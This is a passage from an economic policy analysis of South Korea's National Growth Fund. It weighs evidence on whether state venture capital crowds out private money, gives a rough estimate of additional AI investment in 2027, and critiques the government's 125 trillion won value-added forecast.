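The evidence for state investment in start-ups is more encouraging when private investors also take part. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann, 2015) covers companies in 25 countries. Companies with both government and private venture investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government investors. Countries and years with more government venture capital also had more venture-backed companies in total.

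This suggests that government money mostly adds to private money rather than replacing it. Companies with both government and private investors were also more likely to list on the stock market or be acquired, largely because they had raised more money. The study cannot completely rule out that governments chose companies that were already better, or invested more in places where the market was already growing.

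FuriosaAI, Rebellions and Upstage all had private investors alongside the fund, as do the blind funds, so the study's result is encouraging for both. But the study covered ordinary venture capital, and few of the companies in it are likely to have received hundreds of billions of won from the state at once.

Canada had a much worse experience after it gave savers generous tax credits for putting money into venture funds sponsored by labour unions. Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh found in *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006) that these funds displaced so much private money that the total supply of venture capital may have fallen. The tax credits let savers accept lower returns than other investors, so the funds could outbid private ones for the same companies. Private investors then earned less and had less reason to invest.

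South Korea's public offerings resemble the Canadian programme, with tax relief for savers and first-loss protection on top, but they raised only 1.12 trillion won, which limits the damage they could do. The 7.2 trillion won in blind funds is a more serious concern because it equals about 60% of all venture investment in South Korea in 2024, and managers of other funds have already complained that investors were waiting for the National Growth Fund. The blind funds' managers will spread their investments over several years and also buy shares in some larger companies, so the effect on start-ups in any one year should be smaller than the 60% suggests.

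Nam Jae-woo of the Korea Capital Market Institute also worried that so much money arriving at once would push up start-ups' valuations. The Asia Business Daily reported in *Concentration of Investment in a Few Companies May Inflate Valuations* that higher valuations can look like a healthy increase in investment until the companies fail to raise more money at those valuations. Nam thought that more protection against losses would make managers more careless.

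Nam proposed adding money gradually, tying yearly targets to the supply of good investments, and judging managers on long-term returns and risk management instead of how quickly they spend. Nam predicted these effects and did not measure them, but the prediction fits the jump in AI start-ups' valuations in 2026.

Higher share prices also reduce how much the fund adds to investment. Suppose a start-up would have sold 10% of its shares for 50 billion won, and the fund's arrival lets it sell the same 10% for 60 billion. The company has 10 billion won more to spend, but it gets nothing if a private manager instead buys an early investor's existing shares at the higher price.

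### A rough estimate for 2027

The fund has been running for only a year, and no independent body appears to have estimated how much investment it has added. The National Assembly Budget Office, which gives lawmakers independent analysis, examined the Future Fund in the autumn. 여 (2026) reported in *미래기금 103조 쌓고 국채로 100조 빌린다…예정처 "재정운용 비효율* that the office was concerned the government would deposit 103 trillion won from that fund with financial institutions while borrowing 100 trillion through bonds. This criticism is about how the state manages its cash and has no bearing on whether the National Growth Fund creates investment.

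The largest AI deals of 2026, for Hyundai's AI Factory, Naver's data centre, the Smilegate data centres and the three start-ups, totalled about 5.1 trillion won. The rough estimate in the table is based on the 2027 money being divided in the same way. The percentages are guesses based on the evidence above.

| Recipients | Part of the 10 trillion won | Share that is additional | Additional investment (trillion won) |
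|---|---|---|---|
| Large, creditworthy groups | 5.1 | 5–25% | 0.3–1.3 |
| Data centres built by smaller companies | 1.0 | 25–50% | 0.3–0.5 |
| AI start-ups | 3.9 | 30–60% | 1.2–2.3 |
| Total | 10.0 | 18–41% | 1.8–4.1 |

On these assumptions, the fund would add about 2 to 4 trillion won of AI investment in 2027. The range for large groups goes up to 25% because Hyundai's project received public money for shares as well as a loan, and Hyundai might have bought fewer GPUs without this support. The start-up range is higher because these companies would have struggled to raise such large sums so quickly. It is not higher than that because FuriosaAI and Upstage had other investors and could have raised at least some of the money without the fund.

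The mix of recipients matters more than the total. If start-ups received only 2 trillion won in 2027 and large groups received 7 trillion, the same percentages would give about 1.2 to 3.5 trillion won of additional investment. That split is quite possible because the three best-known AI start-ups have already received their money, and South Korea has few others that could each use several hundred billion won.

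The National AI Computing Center is a case in which large companies did need help. Its two failed tenders are strong evidence that private companies would not have built it on the terms the government first offered. But public money alone did not attract a bidder, and the government also had to loosen those terms. Since Naver and SK Telecom have found private money for data centres elsewhere, some of the center's customers might have rented computing from them instead.

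The FSC could produce a much better estimate by keeping records of the applicants it turns down. Researchers could then compare companies that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. This comparison would not work for the fund's final decisions so far, because the committee had approved all 30 proposals it saw by October 2026. It might work for the earlier stages, where the KDB and the private managers presumably reject many companies.

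### The estimate of 125 trillion won in added value

The Financial Services Commission forecasts up to 125 trillion won in added value, which is the value of a company's output minus what it paid other firms for materials and services. GDP is the total added value across the economy. Over five years, the forecast comes to up to 25 trillion won a year, a little under 1% of South Korea's GDP.

It also comes to 0.83 won of added value for each won of finance. That figure looks like it came from an input-output calculation, a standard method in Korean policy forecasts, though the FSC may have used another one. An input-output calculation traces a project's spending through the builder, the builder's suppliers, and so on. At each step, part of the money becomes Korean wages and profits and part pays for imports.

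If the FSC did use an input–output calculation, its estimate has a serious weakness, because this method includes spending that would have happened anyway. Samsung's chip factory would count in full, even if Samsung would have built it without the loan. Applying the 20 to 40% range from the AI estimate to the whole programme would reduce the 125 trillion won to between 25 and 50 trillion, or 5 to 10 trillion a year. This adjustment is crude, since the fund's other industries may differ from AI.

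During construction, AI projects may also produce less added value per won than the average. If imported processors and equipment made up 70% of the cost of Hyundai's 2.2 trillion won AI Factory, at most 30%, or about 660 billion won, could become added value in South Korea during that period. At the FSC's average ratio, the project would produce 1.8 trillion won. A chip factory or a wind farm would also import some equipment but would need much more Korean construction work.

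The economy has also changed since the FSC made its estimate. When growth was close to zero, a new project could employ people and machines that would otherwise have been idle. By late 2026 the chip boom had raised tax revenue, and electricians, chip engineers and grid connections were in demand. A data centre that hires workers away from another project adds less to GDP than its wage bill would suggest. The boom may not last, though, and public investment could do more good in a slump. The National Assembly Budget Office expects tax revenue to be above trend in 2027 and 2028 but not in 2029 or 2030, as 임 reported.

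On the other hand, the FSC's figure may leave out the most valuable results. An input–output calculation measures what it takes to build and supply a project. It normally misses later gains, such as those that would follow if FuriosaAI sold its chips around the world or if Hyundai's processors helped it make a better self-driving car. These gains could continue for decades, but they are very uncertain, and most would depend on a few companies succeeding against much larger American rivals.

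The 125 trillion won figure is therefore a poor guide to the fund's benefits, which could be larger or smaller. The FSC could make the figure more useful by publishing its method, the share of spending it expects to go on imports, and how much of the investment it thinks companies would have made without the fund.
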